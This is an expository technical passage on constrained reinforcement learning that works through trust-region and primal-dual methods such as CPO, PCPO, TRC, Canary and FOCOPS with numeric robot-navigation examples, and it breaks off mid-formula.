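# Primal-dual and trust-region methods for constrained reinforcement learning, on single tasks and on sequences of tasks

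## Constrained reinforcement learning and ordered tasks

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can while keeping one or more expected costs below set limits. The reward represents the task, such as reaching a destination, and the costs represent whatever the designer wants to keep rare, such as collisions. The two main families of algorithms are trust-region methods, which solve a small constrained problem at every update of the agent's behaviour, and primal-dual methods, which learn a weight for each cost alongside the behaviour and subtract the weighted costs from the reward. Both usually assume a single, fixed task, but many applications don't have one. A teacher may first train the agent on easier versions of the task, or the environment may change while the agent is still learning,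 so behaviour that once kept costs within the limits may later exceed them.

A fixed penalty can be too small to deter bad outcomes. OpenAI's *Safety Gym*, a web page introducing a benchmark of that name, gives the example of a car that earns money for every trip and pays a fine for every collision. If the designer fixes the fine in advance and the pay is high enough, reckless driving is profitable. In the constrained version, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate instead, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets it. Ray, Achiam and Amodei add in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can work out the right fine from the desired collision rate before running the algorithm, and that even a fine that eventually produces a careful car does nothing about collisions during training.

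### A robot among hazards

A task from Ray and colleagues' benchmark can illustrate most of the terms used here. A small robot must drive to a goal, and when it arrives, a new goal appears somewhere else. Circles on the floor mark hazards, which do not block the robot but add a cost of 1 for every time step it spends inside one. The layout changes randomly between episodes, so the robot cannot rely on a memorised route.

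The robot's *policy* π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The *return* of an episode is the sum of its rewards, and J(π) is the expected return of the policy. Many papers weight the reward at step t by γ^t, where the *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

Now shrink the problem to a single fork, with invented numbers and no discounting. The left branch runs straight through the hazards: the robot reaches 8 goals in the episode and spends 40 steps in hazards. The right branch goes round them, for 4 goals and 10 hazard steps. A policy that tosses a fair coin at the fork has an expected return of 6, and this is the *value* V(s) of the fork under that policy. Turning left has an action value Q(s,a) of 8. The *advantage* is the difference,

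$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s),$$

so it is +2 for left and −2 for right. It measures how much better an action does than the policy's own average, and it therefore depends on the policy: for a robot that always turns left, turning left has an advantage of zero. Costs have advantages too. Under the fair coin the cost advantage of left is +15 hazard steps and that of right is −15.

### The constrained Markov decision process

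A Markov decision process is the standard model of such a problem: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a distribution over starting states, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *constrained Markov decision process* (CMDP) adds one or more cost functions C_i, each with a *cost limit* d_i. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, define the *cost return* in the same way as the return, with cost in place of reward:

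$$J_{C_i}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, C_i(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big].$$

A policy is *feasible* if J_{C_i}(π) ≤ d_i for every i. The feasible set contains all such policies, and the problem is to find the one with the highest return. Ray and colleagues drop the discount in their experiments and sum cost over a finite episode. With discounting, hazard steps late in the episode count for less, so a limit of 25 does not mean 25 steps in hazards. The benchmark comes with no limit, so the user has to pick one.

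If the robot turns left with probability p, its return is 4 + 4p and its cost return is 10 + 30p. A limit of 25 undiscounted hazard steps therefore allows p up to one half, and the best feasible policy turns left with probability one half. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but the optimal policy in a CMDP may have to randomise, as *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) stresses.

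The coin example also shows that the constraint is weak, because it applies only to the average cost over episodes. Half of the robot's episodes cost 40 and half cost 10, but the policy is feasible because the average is 25. The constraint does not limit the cost of a particular episode, let alone a particular time step. The robot also gains nothing by going far below the limit. Ray and colleagues see this as an advantage of the formulation, because most safety requirements have a point past which further reductions make nobody usefully safer.

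### From data to a better policy

When the policy is a neural network with parameters θ, it is impossible to check every policy and pick the best. The *policy gradient* approach runs the current policy for a batch of episodes, estimates the advantage of the actions it took, and shifts θ so that actions with a positive advantage become more likely. The average of A(s,a)∇log π(a|s) over the batch gives the direction in which the return rises fastest. Choosing how far to move in that direction is harder, because the advantages describe the old policy in the states it visits. After a large change, the robot drives into parts of the room where little data was collected, and Achiam and colleagues note that neural network policies are prone to collapse after a bad update.

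A step size therefore needs a measure of how much the behaviour changes, as opposed to the parameters. The usual one is the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which at a state s is

$$D_{KL}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)[s] = \sum_a \pi'(a|s)\,\log\frac{\pi'(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they differ more. If the old policy turns left half the time, a new policy that turns left 60% of the time has a divergence of about 0.02, and one that turns left 90% of the time has a divergence of about 0.37. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the old and new policies in the 90% case gives about 0.51.

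*Trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), from 2015, turns this into a rule. Each update looks for the policy that scores best on the old policy's advantages, in the states that the old policy visited, without straying further than a set average divergence δ:

$$\pi_{k+1} = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.$$

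Here d^{π_k} is the distribution of states under the current policy π_k, and the policies within δ of π_k make up the *trust region*. With δ = 0.02, one update can raise the robot's probability of turning left at the fork from 50% to almost 60%. The return rises from 6 to about 6.4, but the cost return also rises, from 25 to about 28, which is over the limit, because the update does not include cost. Achiam and colleagues proposed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which adds a constraint on the estimated cost return to the same update.

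*Proximal policy optimization* (PPO), from 2017, gets a similar effect by cheaper means. It works with the ratio r between the new and the old probability of each action taken. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, set out its objective as the average of

$$\min\big(r\,A,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A\big),$$

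where "clip" holds the ratio between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, raising the probability of a good action from 0.5 improves the objective until it reaches 0.6, where r is 1.2, and after that the objective is flat. For a bad action the objective goes flat at 0.4. The clip takes away the incentive to go further but forbids nothing, so PPO gives no hard bound on how far a policy moves. PPO is as blind to cost as TRPO. PPO-Lagrangian repairs this by charging the agent a learned price per unit of cost, the Lagrange multiplier.

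### Three demands that go by the name of safety

Someone who asks for a safe learning robot may mean that its final policy should be feasible, that every policy it uses during training should be feasible too, or that it should never enter a hazard, during training or afterwards. Papers easily switch between these demands, but a method that meets one can completely fail the next.

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) records whether several dozen algorithms have theoretical guarantees of safety after convergence, during training, or both. It lists neither guarantee for CPO, PPO-Lagrangian, or the variant of PPO-Lagrangian in which a controller sets the multiplier. Achiam and colleagues, however, claim that CPO guarantees near-satisfaction of the constraints at every iteration. The two accounts probably differ because this guarantee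 applies to an idealised update, which the practical algorithm only approximates.

Ruling out every unsafe event requires a constraint on the cost of each step that holds with probability one. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes such constraints as much harder to handle than cumulative ones, because the policy must stay inside the safe region under every random outcome, and notes that engineers often enforce them from outside the learner, for instance by filtering its actions. Wachi and colleagues observe that the stricter formulations also usually yield less reward.

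A limit on expected cost can bound the probability of an unsafe event, because the probability that an episode contains any hazard step is never more than the expected number of hazard steps. A limit of 0.01 means that at most one episode in a hundred enters a hazard, but a limit of 25 gives no information, since a probability never exceeds 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the bound where it is informative. It constructs a cost function for which keeping the cost return at or below zero also keeps the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state within a chosen tolerance. This guarantee is exact without discounting and approximate with it. A low probability of entering a hazard does not imply a low expected cost. For example, a robot that enters a hazard in one episode out of a hundred and stays there for 500 steps has an expected cost of 5.

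Trust-region methods such as CPO try to keep the policy feasible at every update, whereas basic primal-dual methods guarantee at most a feasible final policy. Neither family rules out every unsafe event.

### Counting violations during training

Judging what happens on the way to the final policy takes a running total. Let π_k be the policy that the agent uses in episode k. *Violation regret* over K episodes is

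$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big[J_C(\pi_k)-d\big]_+,$$

where [x]₊ equals x when x is positive and zero otherwise. Efroni and colleagues define it this way, taking the largest such sum when there are several constraints. They also define a weaker version without the bracket, in which cost below the limit offsets cost above it. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, call the two versions strong and weak regret, and write them with the signs reversed, since their constraints are quantities that must stay *above* a threshold.

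Suppose the robot's learning algorithm alternates between always turning left and always turning right, with the limit still at 25.

| Episode | Cost return of the policy | Cost return minus limit | Added to violation regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | +15 | 15 |
| 2 | 10 | −15 | 0 |
| 3 | 40 | +15 | 15 |
| 4 | 10 | −15 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 0 | 30 |

The signed sum is zero even though the robot used an infeasible policy in every second episode, while the violation regret is 30. Müller and colleagues use the same alternating pattern to argue that a guarantee on the signed sum does little to ensure safety during learning, since a vehicle that hits a wall does not undo the damage by driving too cautiously next time.

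The argument is good, but it implies slightly more than a CMDP can guarantee. The coin-tossing robot is feasible and has zero violation regret, yet it also spends 40 steps in hazards in about half its episodes, so over a long run it does the same harm as the alternating robot. If violation regret is small relative to the number of episodes, most of the policies used in training exceeded the limit by little or nothing. Someone who stops training at an arbitrary moment therefore probably has a feasible or nearly feasible policy, whereas with the alternating robot the chance is only one half.

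Ray and colleagues instead recommend counting all cost, by dividing total cost by the number of training steps. They argue that equal sums of cost usually mean equal amounts of harm, whether or not the cost fell above a limit. On their measure, the four episodes in the table average 25 and look fine. They acknowledge that a run whose cost swings widely can score the same as a steady one. The choice of measure depends on whether one cares about the harm done or about the reliability of the policy at each moment. Experimental papers differ on this choice, which makes their results harder to compare than they look.

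### When tasks come in order

A CMDP describes one task. Coursey and colleagues extend it to a sequence by letting the transition probabilities, reward function, cost functions and cost limits depend on the task. For the robot, a change of dynamics might be a worn wheel that makes it drift, and a change of reward might be an order to push a box to the goal instead of driving there. The cost function changes if fragile vases start to count as well as hazards, and the limit changes if the owner lowers it from 25 steps to 10. Changes to the dynamics, cost functions or limits can make a feasible policy infeasible. A change of reward alone leaves a given policy feasible because its cost return stays the same, but the agent will go on learning, and the new reward may lead it towards the hazards.

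Ray and colleagues conjecture that cost functions carry over between tasks better than reward functions do. For example, a rule against hitting people applies whatever the robot is building. This is plausible, but it concerns only how the constraint is specified. A robot may still start breaking an unchanged rule when its wheel wears down.

Who decides the order makes a large difference. In a *curriculum*, a teacher (a person or a program) picks the training tasks to help the learner reach a target task. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of Quick Chess, which starts children on a five-by-five board with only pawns and adds pieces until they are playing the full game. The paper's general definition of a curriculum is a graph in which each node holds experience to train on, the edges show which nodes must come before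 others, and every path ends at the target. The most common case is a plain list of tasks. The paper's tasks are ordinary Markov decision processes, with no costs or limits, but the idea extends easily to a teacher who keeps the environment fixed and changes only the cost limit.

In a *continual sequence*, the learner does not control the order of tasks and must handle each one as it arrives. Narvekar and colleagues note that the tasks in this kind of lifelong learning may be unrelated, whereas a teacher designing a curriculum would leave out any task that hurts performance on the target. The two settings also define success differently. In a curriculum, it doesn't matter if a chess player gets worse at an earlier task such as the pawns-only game. In a continual sequence, an old task may return, so Coursey and colleagues require the current policy to keep its return on every earlier task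 within a tolerance of the best achieved there, and its cost return within that task's limits. They assume the learner knows when the task changes, which is often not the case in real environments.

*Forgetting* is the loss of performance on an earlier task after training on later ones. Coursey and colleagues measure it when a task returns, as the average return over the last 20 episodes of the previous visit minus the average return over the first 20 episodes of the new one. A robot that left a task with a return of 20 and comes back to it at 14 has forgotten 6. They also normalise this difference by dividing it by the robot's gain from training. If the robot began at 5, it had gained 15, so its normalised forgetting is 0.4. Both measures use only reward. If the robot comes back with the same return but its cost return has risen from 20 to 60, its forgetting is zero, and the increase appears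 only in the separate total of costs. A robot can also lose reward without violating the constraint more often. In two of their three benchmarks the constraint is a speed limit, which a robot that has forgotten how to run will seldom break.

*Forward transfer* is how much training on earlier tasks helps with a later one. Narvekar and colleagues list several ways to measure it, all of which compare a learner trained on earlier tasks with one that starts from scratch on the target task. *Jumpstart* is the difference in initial performance, *time to threshold* is how much sooner the learner reaches a chosen return, and *asymptotic performance* is the difference in final performance. Transfer can also be negative, when the earlier training makes the later task harder to learn.

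All these comparisons depend on whether time spent on the earlier tasks counts. Narvekar and colleagues call it weak transfer when the evaluation ignores that time and strong transfer when it includes it. When there is a cost limit, the same question arises for cost. Hazard steps in a simulator harm nobody and can reasonably be left out, but if the robot practised on a real floor, a curriculum that halves the violations on the target task may still have caused more of them overall.

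## Trust-region updates and the bound on each step

Keeping every policy feasible during training requires predicting the next policy's cost return before running it. The available data come from the current policy, which visits somewhat different states. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) relies on a theorem that bounds the error of predictions made from such data. At ordinary settings, the bound is too loose to certify that the next policy is feasible. Any safety CPO has in practice comes mostly from short steps, a check before each update, and a recovery step after a bad one.

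### Forecasting cost from old data

The derivation starts from an identity that Kakade and Langford published in 2002. For an old policy π and a new policy π′,

$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi'},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big].$$

Here d^{π′}(s) is the fraction of the new policy's discounted time spent in state s. The factor 1/(1−γ) converts these fractions into totals, since an endless run at γ = 0.99 has a discounted length of 100 steps. The new policy's extra cost is therefore the sum, over the states it visits, of how much more its actions cost than the old policy's actions cost on average in the same state. The same identity holds for reward.

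The identity is exact, but it requires states drawn from d^{π′}, and the new policy π′ has not been run. CPO instead uses d^π, the distribution of states in the data. The recorded actions also came from the old policy π, so CPO corrects for this by multiplying each advantage by π′(a|s)/π(a|s). The result is a *surrogate*, an estimate that has the same value and gradient as the true cost return at π.

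A robot choosing its route at two forks shows where the error comes from. At the first fork, the right branch has zero cost and the left branch leads to the second fork. There, a shortcut has a cost of 40, one for each hazard step, and a detour has zero cost. The robot takes each branch with probability 1/2, so its expected undiscounted cost return is 10. The cost advantages are ±10 at the first fork and ±20 at the second.

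Under a new policy, the robot turns left 60% of the time and, at the second fork, takes the short cut 60% of the time. This policy's average cost advantage is 2 at the first fork and 4 at the second. The old policy reached the second fork in half its episodes, so the surrogate is 10 + 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 14. The new policy reaches it in 60% of its episodes, so the true cost return is 14.4. With both probabilities at 90%, the surrogate is 26 and the true value is 32.4. The change in each probability is four times as large as before, and the error is sixteen times as large.

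### Bounding the error

Achiam and colleagues bound this error using the *total variation* between the two policies at a state, which is half the summed absolute difference between their action probabilities:

$$D_{TV}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)[s]=\tfrac12\sum_a|\pi'(a|s)-\pi(a|s)|.$$

Going from 50% to 60% at a fork gives a total variation of 0.1.

Let ε be the largest average cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. Swapping one distribution of states for another can change the average advantage by at most ε times the summed absolute difference between the two distributions. Achiam and colleagues prove that this difference is at most 2γ/(1−γ) times the average total variation of the policies, taken over the old policy's states. Putting the pieces together gives

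$$J_C(\pi')-J_C(\pi)\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi},\,a\sim\pi'}\big[A_C^{\pi}(s,a)\big]+\frac{2\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\ \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi}}\big[D_{TV}(\pi'\,\|\,\pi)[s]\big].$$

The horizon 1/(1−γ) appears twice in the error term because a changed action alters where the robot is at every later step, and the cost adds up over all those steps.

Trust regions limit the KL divergence, so the total variation must still be bounded in terms of KL. Pinsker's inequality bounds total variation by √(KL/2). The average of a square root never exceeds the square root of the average, so if the average divergence is at most δ, the average total variation is at most √(δ/2).

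An algorithm could add the whole error term to the cost constraint and subtract a similar one from the reward objective. Given exact advantages and a feasible starting policy, every later policy would then be feasible and the return would never fall. Achiam and colleagues reject this version because its steps would be too small, and a calculation supports this. If γ = 0.99, ε = 0.1 and the policy is one unit of cost below its limit, even an update that does not raise the surrogate cost may move the policy by a divergence of only about 5×10⁻⁷. For example, a robot that turns left at a fork with probability 50% could raise that probability only to 50.05%.

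CPO drops the error terms and relies on a trust region of fixed size:

$$\begin{aligned}\pi_{k+1}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ &\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^{\pi_k},\,a\sim\pi}\big[A^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\\ \text{subject to}\quad & \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi,\,s\sim d^{\pi_k}}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big]\le(1-\gamma)\,\big(d-J_C(\pi_k)\big),\qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_k)\le\delta.\end{aligned}$$

The first constraint keeps the surrogate cost return within the limit, so the true cost return can exceed the limit only by the error of the surrogate. This is Proposition 2 of the CPO paper:

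$$J_C(\pi_{k+1})\ \le\ d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

### What the bound is worth

With γ = 0.99, δ = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the slack above the limit is 0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1 / 0.0001, or about 140. If each step has a cost of 0 or 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the bound excludes nothing. An ε of 0.1 is modest. It arises when two equally likely actions in a state have cost advantages of +1 and −1, and the update moves one of them from 50% to 55%. Reducing the slack below 1 would require a δ near 5×10⁻⁷, the tiny step that CPO was meant to avoid. At the settings of the CPO experiments, γ = 0.995 and δ = 0.01, the same ε gives a slack of about 563, while the maximum possible total is 200.

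A cruder argument gives a tighter bound in this example. No state has an average cost advantage above ε, so the identity alone implies that one update raises the cost return by at most ε/(1−γ), which is 10 here. If the old policy was feasible, the new one therefore exceeds the limit by at most 10. Proposition 2 gives a tighter bound only when δ is below about 5×10⁻⁵. An excess of 10 is still large relative to a limit of 25. Also, ε is a maximum over all states under a policy that has not yet run, so nobody can measure it in a large problem.

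The proposition justifies the form of the update. It shows that the possible violation shrinks with the trust region, and that long horizons are the main difficulty. But at these settings it guarantees nothing useful about any particular robot, so Wachi and colleagues have good reason to list CPO as having no guarantee of safety during training.

### The update that people run

Even the idealised update is too hard to solve for a neural network, so CPO simplifies it around the current parameters θ_k. Write x for the change in parameters, g for the gradient of the reward surrogate, b for the gradient of the cost surrogate, and c = J_C(π_k) − d for the current violation, which is negative when there is room to spare. Reward and cost become linear in x. The KL divergence has zero value and zero slope at the current policy, so its first useful approximation is quadratic, with a matrix H of second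 derivatives:

$$\max_x\ g^{\top}x\quad\text{subject to}\quad c+b^{\top}x\le 0,\qquad \tfrac12\,x^{\top}Hx\le\delta.$$

This problem may have thousands of unknowns, but it has only two constraints. Its *dual* is an equivalent problem whose unknowns are one multiplier per constraint, λ for the trust region and ν for the cost. With a single cost, Achiam and colleagues solve the dual by formula, and the step is then

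$$x=\frac{1}{\lambda}\,H^{-1}(g-\nu\,b).$$

The multiplier ν is a price on cost, and CPO computes it afresh at every update.

An example with two parameters shows the geometry. Let H be the identity matrix, g = (1, 1), b = (1, 0) and δ = 0.02. Both parameters then raise reward equally, but only the first raises cost, and the trust region is a disc of radius 0.2. TRPO ignores cost and moves straight along g to (0.141, 0.141). If the policy is 0.05 below its limit, so that c = −0.05, this step overshoots the limit by 0.091. CPO moves the first parameter by the permitted 0.05 and the second as far as the trust region then allows, ending at (0.05, 0.194). Its forecast gain in reward is 0.244, slightly below TRPO's 0.283. The multiplier on the cost constraint is ν ≈ 0.74, so 0.01 more room under the limit would raise the forecast gain by about 0.0074.

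The matrix H is hard to store and invert for large networks because its number of entries is the square of the number of parameters. Even the small network that Achiam and colleagues used for a four-legged robot has about 4,500 parameters, so H has about 20 million entries. CPO avoids inverting H by using the *conjugate gradient* method, which approximates H⁻¹g by repeatedly multiplying H by vectors. These products can be computed without storing H.

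The resulting step may break the constraints because the linear and quadratic approximations are only locally accurate. A *backtracking line search* therefore tries the full step first, then shorter and shorter ones, until the surrogate cost and the KL divergence, both estimated from the batch, are within their limits. This can detect linearisation errors, but not errors in the surrogate itself or in the data.

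Sampling error alone can be substantial. For a simulated humanoid, Achiam and colleagues collected 50,000 steps per update in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, enough for 50 full-length episodes. With 50 episodes from the coin-tossing robot of the first section, each containing 40 or 10 hazard steps, the standard error of the estimated cost return would be about 2. Gradients are harder to estimate than averages. With the more complex robots, when cost advantages were estimated from full episode totals, the cost gradient was greatly overestimated and the algorithm took unsafe steps. An overestimated gradient is presumably most dangerous when the cost is above the limit, because it makes a small retreat look sufficient. The remedy was to rely more on a learned prediction of future cost.

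Achiam and colleagues also add a safety margin, which they call *cost shaping*. They increase the cost of each step by the probability, according to a learned model, that the robot will enter an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps (20 for the four-legged robot and the humanoid). This probability is never negative, so a policy that keeps the shaped cost return within the limit also keeps the original cost return within it. The added cost also gives the learner a signal before the robot enters an unsafe state, while the original cost is still zero.

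### Recovering from a violation

Suppose that a bad update has left the policy well over its limit, with c = 0.3 in the two-parameter example. The first parameter would have to fall by 0.3, but the trust region reaches only 0.2 in any direction, so no permitted step restores feasibility. CPO then forgets about reward and reduces cost as fast as the trust region allows:

$$x=-\sqrt{\frac{2\delta}{b^{\top}H^{-1}b}}\;H^{-1}b.$$

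In the example this is a move to (−0.2, 0). The forecast violation falls from 0.3 to 0.1, and the forecast reward falls by 0.2. If the gradients stayed the same, the next update would be an ordinary one. It would move by (−0.1, 0.173), which would remove the remaining violation and gain a little reward.

CPO switches to recovery when c exceeds √(2δ·bᵀH⁻¹b), which is 0.2 here. Below that threshold, it can repair a violation and pursue reward in the same step. Above it, larger violations take more recovery steps, and the policy remains infeasible throughout. The formula covers only one constraint, because with several, the direction that lowers one cost fastest may raise another. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) argues that CPO's approximations make infeasible updates common, and that the extra recovery steps waste samples and don't always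 work.

### Improving first and projecting afterwards

*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (PCPO; Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) removes the separate recovery mode. Each update first takes an ordinary TRPO step to improve reward. If that step violates the linearised cost constraint, PCPO then *projects* the result onto the constraint, which means moving to the nearest point that satisfies it.

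| Method | Step from c = −0.05 | Forecast change in reward | Step from c = 0.3 | Forecast change in reward | Forecast violation left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO | (0.141, 0.141) | +0.283 | (0.141, 0.141) | +0.283 | 0.441 |
| CPO | (0.05, 0.194) | +0.244 | (−0.2, 0) | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| PCPO | (0.05, 0.141) | +0.191 | (−0.3, 0.141) | −0.159 | 0 |

From a feasible policy, PCPO gains less reward than CPO because it picks its direction before accounting for cost, and projecting back leaves part of the trust region unused. From the infeasible policy, PCPO looks better than CPO because it removes the whole violation and loses less reward, but its step has length 0.33 in a trust region of radius 0.2. The divergence is about 0.055, nearly three times δ, so the forecasts are less reliable when the policy already violates the constraint.

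Yang and colleagues account for this in their theory. They prove the same bound as Proposition 2 when the starting policy is feasible. When it is infeasible, they add a term to δ in the bound that grows with the square of the current violation. In the example, the added term raises the slack by a factor of about 1.8, not counting any change in ε.

The two versions of PCPO define "nearest" differently. One measures the distance between parameters, and the other uses KL divergence to measure the distance between behaviours. They give the same result in the table because H is the identity, but in general they converge to different policies, and only the KL version comes with the bounds. Across four tasks, Yang and colleagues report around 15% more reward and 3.5 times fewer violations than earlier methods, but Zhang and colleagues note that PCPO does not consistently beat CPO.

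### Constraining the tail of the cost distribution

CPO and PCPO both limit the mean cost. An alternative is to limit the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost of the worst episodes, such as the worst eighth. The coin-tossing robot has a mean cost of 25, but its average cost over the worst eighth of episodes is 40.

It is hard to predict the tail of the cost distribution for a policy that has not run. In *TRC*, Kim and Oh (2022) assume that the discounted cost of an episode follows a normal distribution, whose tail depends only on the mean and the variance. The CVaR for the worst eighth of episodes is then the mean plus about 1.65 standard deviations. They derive surrogates for the mean cost and the mean squared cost, and the algorithm then proceeds like CPO, with a linearised constraint and a recovery step that lowers only the CVaR. Their theorem adds an error term that grows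 with the distance between the old and new policies, but the practical update drops it, as CPO's does.

Kim and Oh also tested the trained policies on a real wheeled robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. Over ten episodes each, the TRC policy never hit an obstacle, while the CPO policy hit an obstacle in four. A primal-dual method with a CVaR constraint also had no collisions, but its total reward was negative. The comparison favours TRC, but ten episodes is a small sample. A robot that crashes in a quarter of episodes would still get through ten without a crash about one time in eighteen.

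Assuming a normal distribution can overestimate or underestimate risk. The coin-tossing robot has a standard deviation of 15, so the formula puts its CVaR near 50, which is higher than the cost of any episode. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, found the more dangerous error, an underestimate. On one of their tasks the limit was 6.1 standard deviations above the mean, where a normal distribution predicts about one violation in a billion episodes, but the actual rate was about one in 500.

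Their method, Canary, limits the probability that an episode's cost C exceeds a threshold ℓ, and makes no assumption about the shape of the distribution. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which holds for any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ:

$$P(C\ge \ell)\ \le\ \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+(\ell-\mu)^2}\qquad\text{for }\mu<\ell.$$

To keep this below 2%, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations under the threshold. For a normal distribution, about two would be enough. For the coin-tossing robot, Canary would require a threshold of at least 130, even though no episode costs more than 40.

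To use CPO's method, Canary has to express the squared cost of an episode as a sum over steps. Without discounting, a step with cost c_t contributes c_t² + 2y_t c_t, where y_t is the cost so far. Three hazard steps that each cost 1 contribute 1, 3 and 5, which add up to 9, the square of the total cost. The state must therefore include the cost so far. During recovery, the algorithm first brings the mean under the threshold, then reduces the violation of the Cantelli constraint, and only then returns to improving reward. The worst-case bound keeps CPO's factor of 1/(1−γ)², and Tangri and Calliess acknowledge that it leaves out errors in the estimated advantages and moments.

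They trained each method 30 times on each of three tasks with a tolerance of 2%. In 82 of the 90 Canary runs, the average violation probability over the second half of training was within the tolerance. This criterion excludes the early part of training, when violations are usually most likely.

Canary's reliability came with lower reward. On a four-legged robot with a battery budget, Canary earned 81, while a version of CPO whose cost was 1 for each episode over the threshold and 0 otherwise earned 203. That version violated the threshold in 3% of episodes, and none of its runs met the tolerance. On a navigation task much like the one with the hazards, a trust-region method with a CVaR constraint was as reliable as Canary, at 26 runs out of 30, and had a higher average reward.

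More surprisingly, every Canary run on these two tasks ended with the Cantelli constraint itself violated. The runs that stayed within 2% did so only because the inequality is so conservative. Canary's record is therefore due more to a large built-in margin than to exact enforcement, much as cost shaping helps CPO.

### Limiting cost per step in the long run

A limit on discounted cost gives little weight to late costs, which is a problem for a machine meant to run for years. *ACPO* (Agnihotri, Jain and Luo, 2024) instead constrains the long-run average cost per step. Setting the discount factor γ close to 1 is not a safe substitute, because even after CPO's bound is multiplied by 1−γ to convert total cost into cost per step, its slack contains a factor of 1/(1−γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1.

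ACPO replaces the horizon with a constant that describes how quickly the robot's state stops depending on where it started. The slack then depends on this constant, on δ, and on the current violation. Agnihotri and colleagues compute the constant as the maximum over policies of 1/√(1−λ₂), where λ₂ is the largest eigenvalue below 1 of the state transition matrix. They use the constant to bound how far the long-run distribution of states can shift.

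That constant looks too small. Consider a robot that moves between two rooms. When it chooses to stay in a room, it slips out by accident 1% of the time, and when it chooses to leave, it succeeds 99% of the time. The constant for this example is about 7. If the robot switches from always choosing to stay to choosing to leave the first room in 1% of its steps there, then under the inequality its long-run share of time in that room should change by at most about 0.035. Instead, the share falls from one half to about one third. The inequality as printed therefore cannot hold in general, and the bound on violations that relies on it would need a larger constant.

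ACPO also changes the recovery step. CPO's recovery moves only against the cost gradient, whereas ACPO's mixes in a move against the *reward* gradient, because Agnihotri and colleagues reason that less reward also means less cost in their environments. In the two-parameter example, a mix of 75% and 25% moves to (−0.185, −0.035), which lowers cost less and loses more reward than CPO's recovery does. Agnihotri and colleagues are unclear about the benefit. They write that pure cost recovery does not give the best performance, but also that it is one of the two best settings.

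ACPO performed well in the paper's experiments, which used five runs per task. On a task where a four-legged robot collects some objects and avoids others, it earned 41% more average reward than CPO and 62% more than PCPO while satisfying the constraint. CPO and PCPO used a discount factor of 0.999 in training, so they optimised a slightly different quantity from the average reward used to compare the methods.

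### Avoiding second derivatives

The matrix H makes all these methods slow and adds approximation errors. In *Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2022) keep PCPO's two stages but carry out both with ordinary gradient steps. Their algorithm, CUP, needs neither H nor a linearised constraint. They also extend CPO's bound to the advantage estimates that practitioners use, which mix a learned prediction with observed totals. However, the extended bound contains a factor that grows with the number of states, so it gives no finite value for a robot with continuous positions and speeds.

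First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space (FOCOPS) takes a different route. Zhang and colleagues set the neural network aside for a moment and ask which policy of any kind would solve CPO's idealised update. If the current policy is feasible, the answer has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi_k(a|s)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{A^{\pi_k}(s,a)-\nu\,A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)}{\lambda}\Big).$$

An action becomes more likely if its reward advantage exceeds ν times its cost advantage, and λ controls how much the probabilities change. At the single fork in the first section, turning left had a reward advantage of +2 and a cost advantage of +15. With λ = 5 and ν = 0.1 per hazard step, the probability of turning left rises from 50% to 55%. With ν = 0.2, it falls to 40%. The change switches from an increase to a decrease at ν = 2/15, or about 0.13. FOCOPS then trains the network to match π\* as closely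 as it can, ignoring states where the network has already moved too far from the old policy.

CPO's worst-case bound applies to π\* when the multipliers solve the dual problem exactly. Solving it is impractical in large problems, because it requires a sum or integral over all actions in every state. Zhang and colleagues therefore fix λ in advance and adjust ν a little at each update:

$$\nu\ \leftarrow\ \big[\nu-\alpha\,(d-J_C(\pi_k))\big]_{0}^{\nu_{\max}},$$

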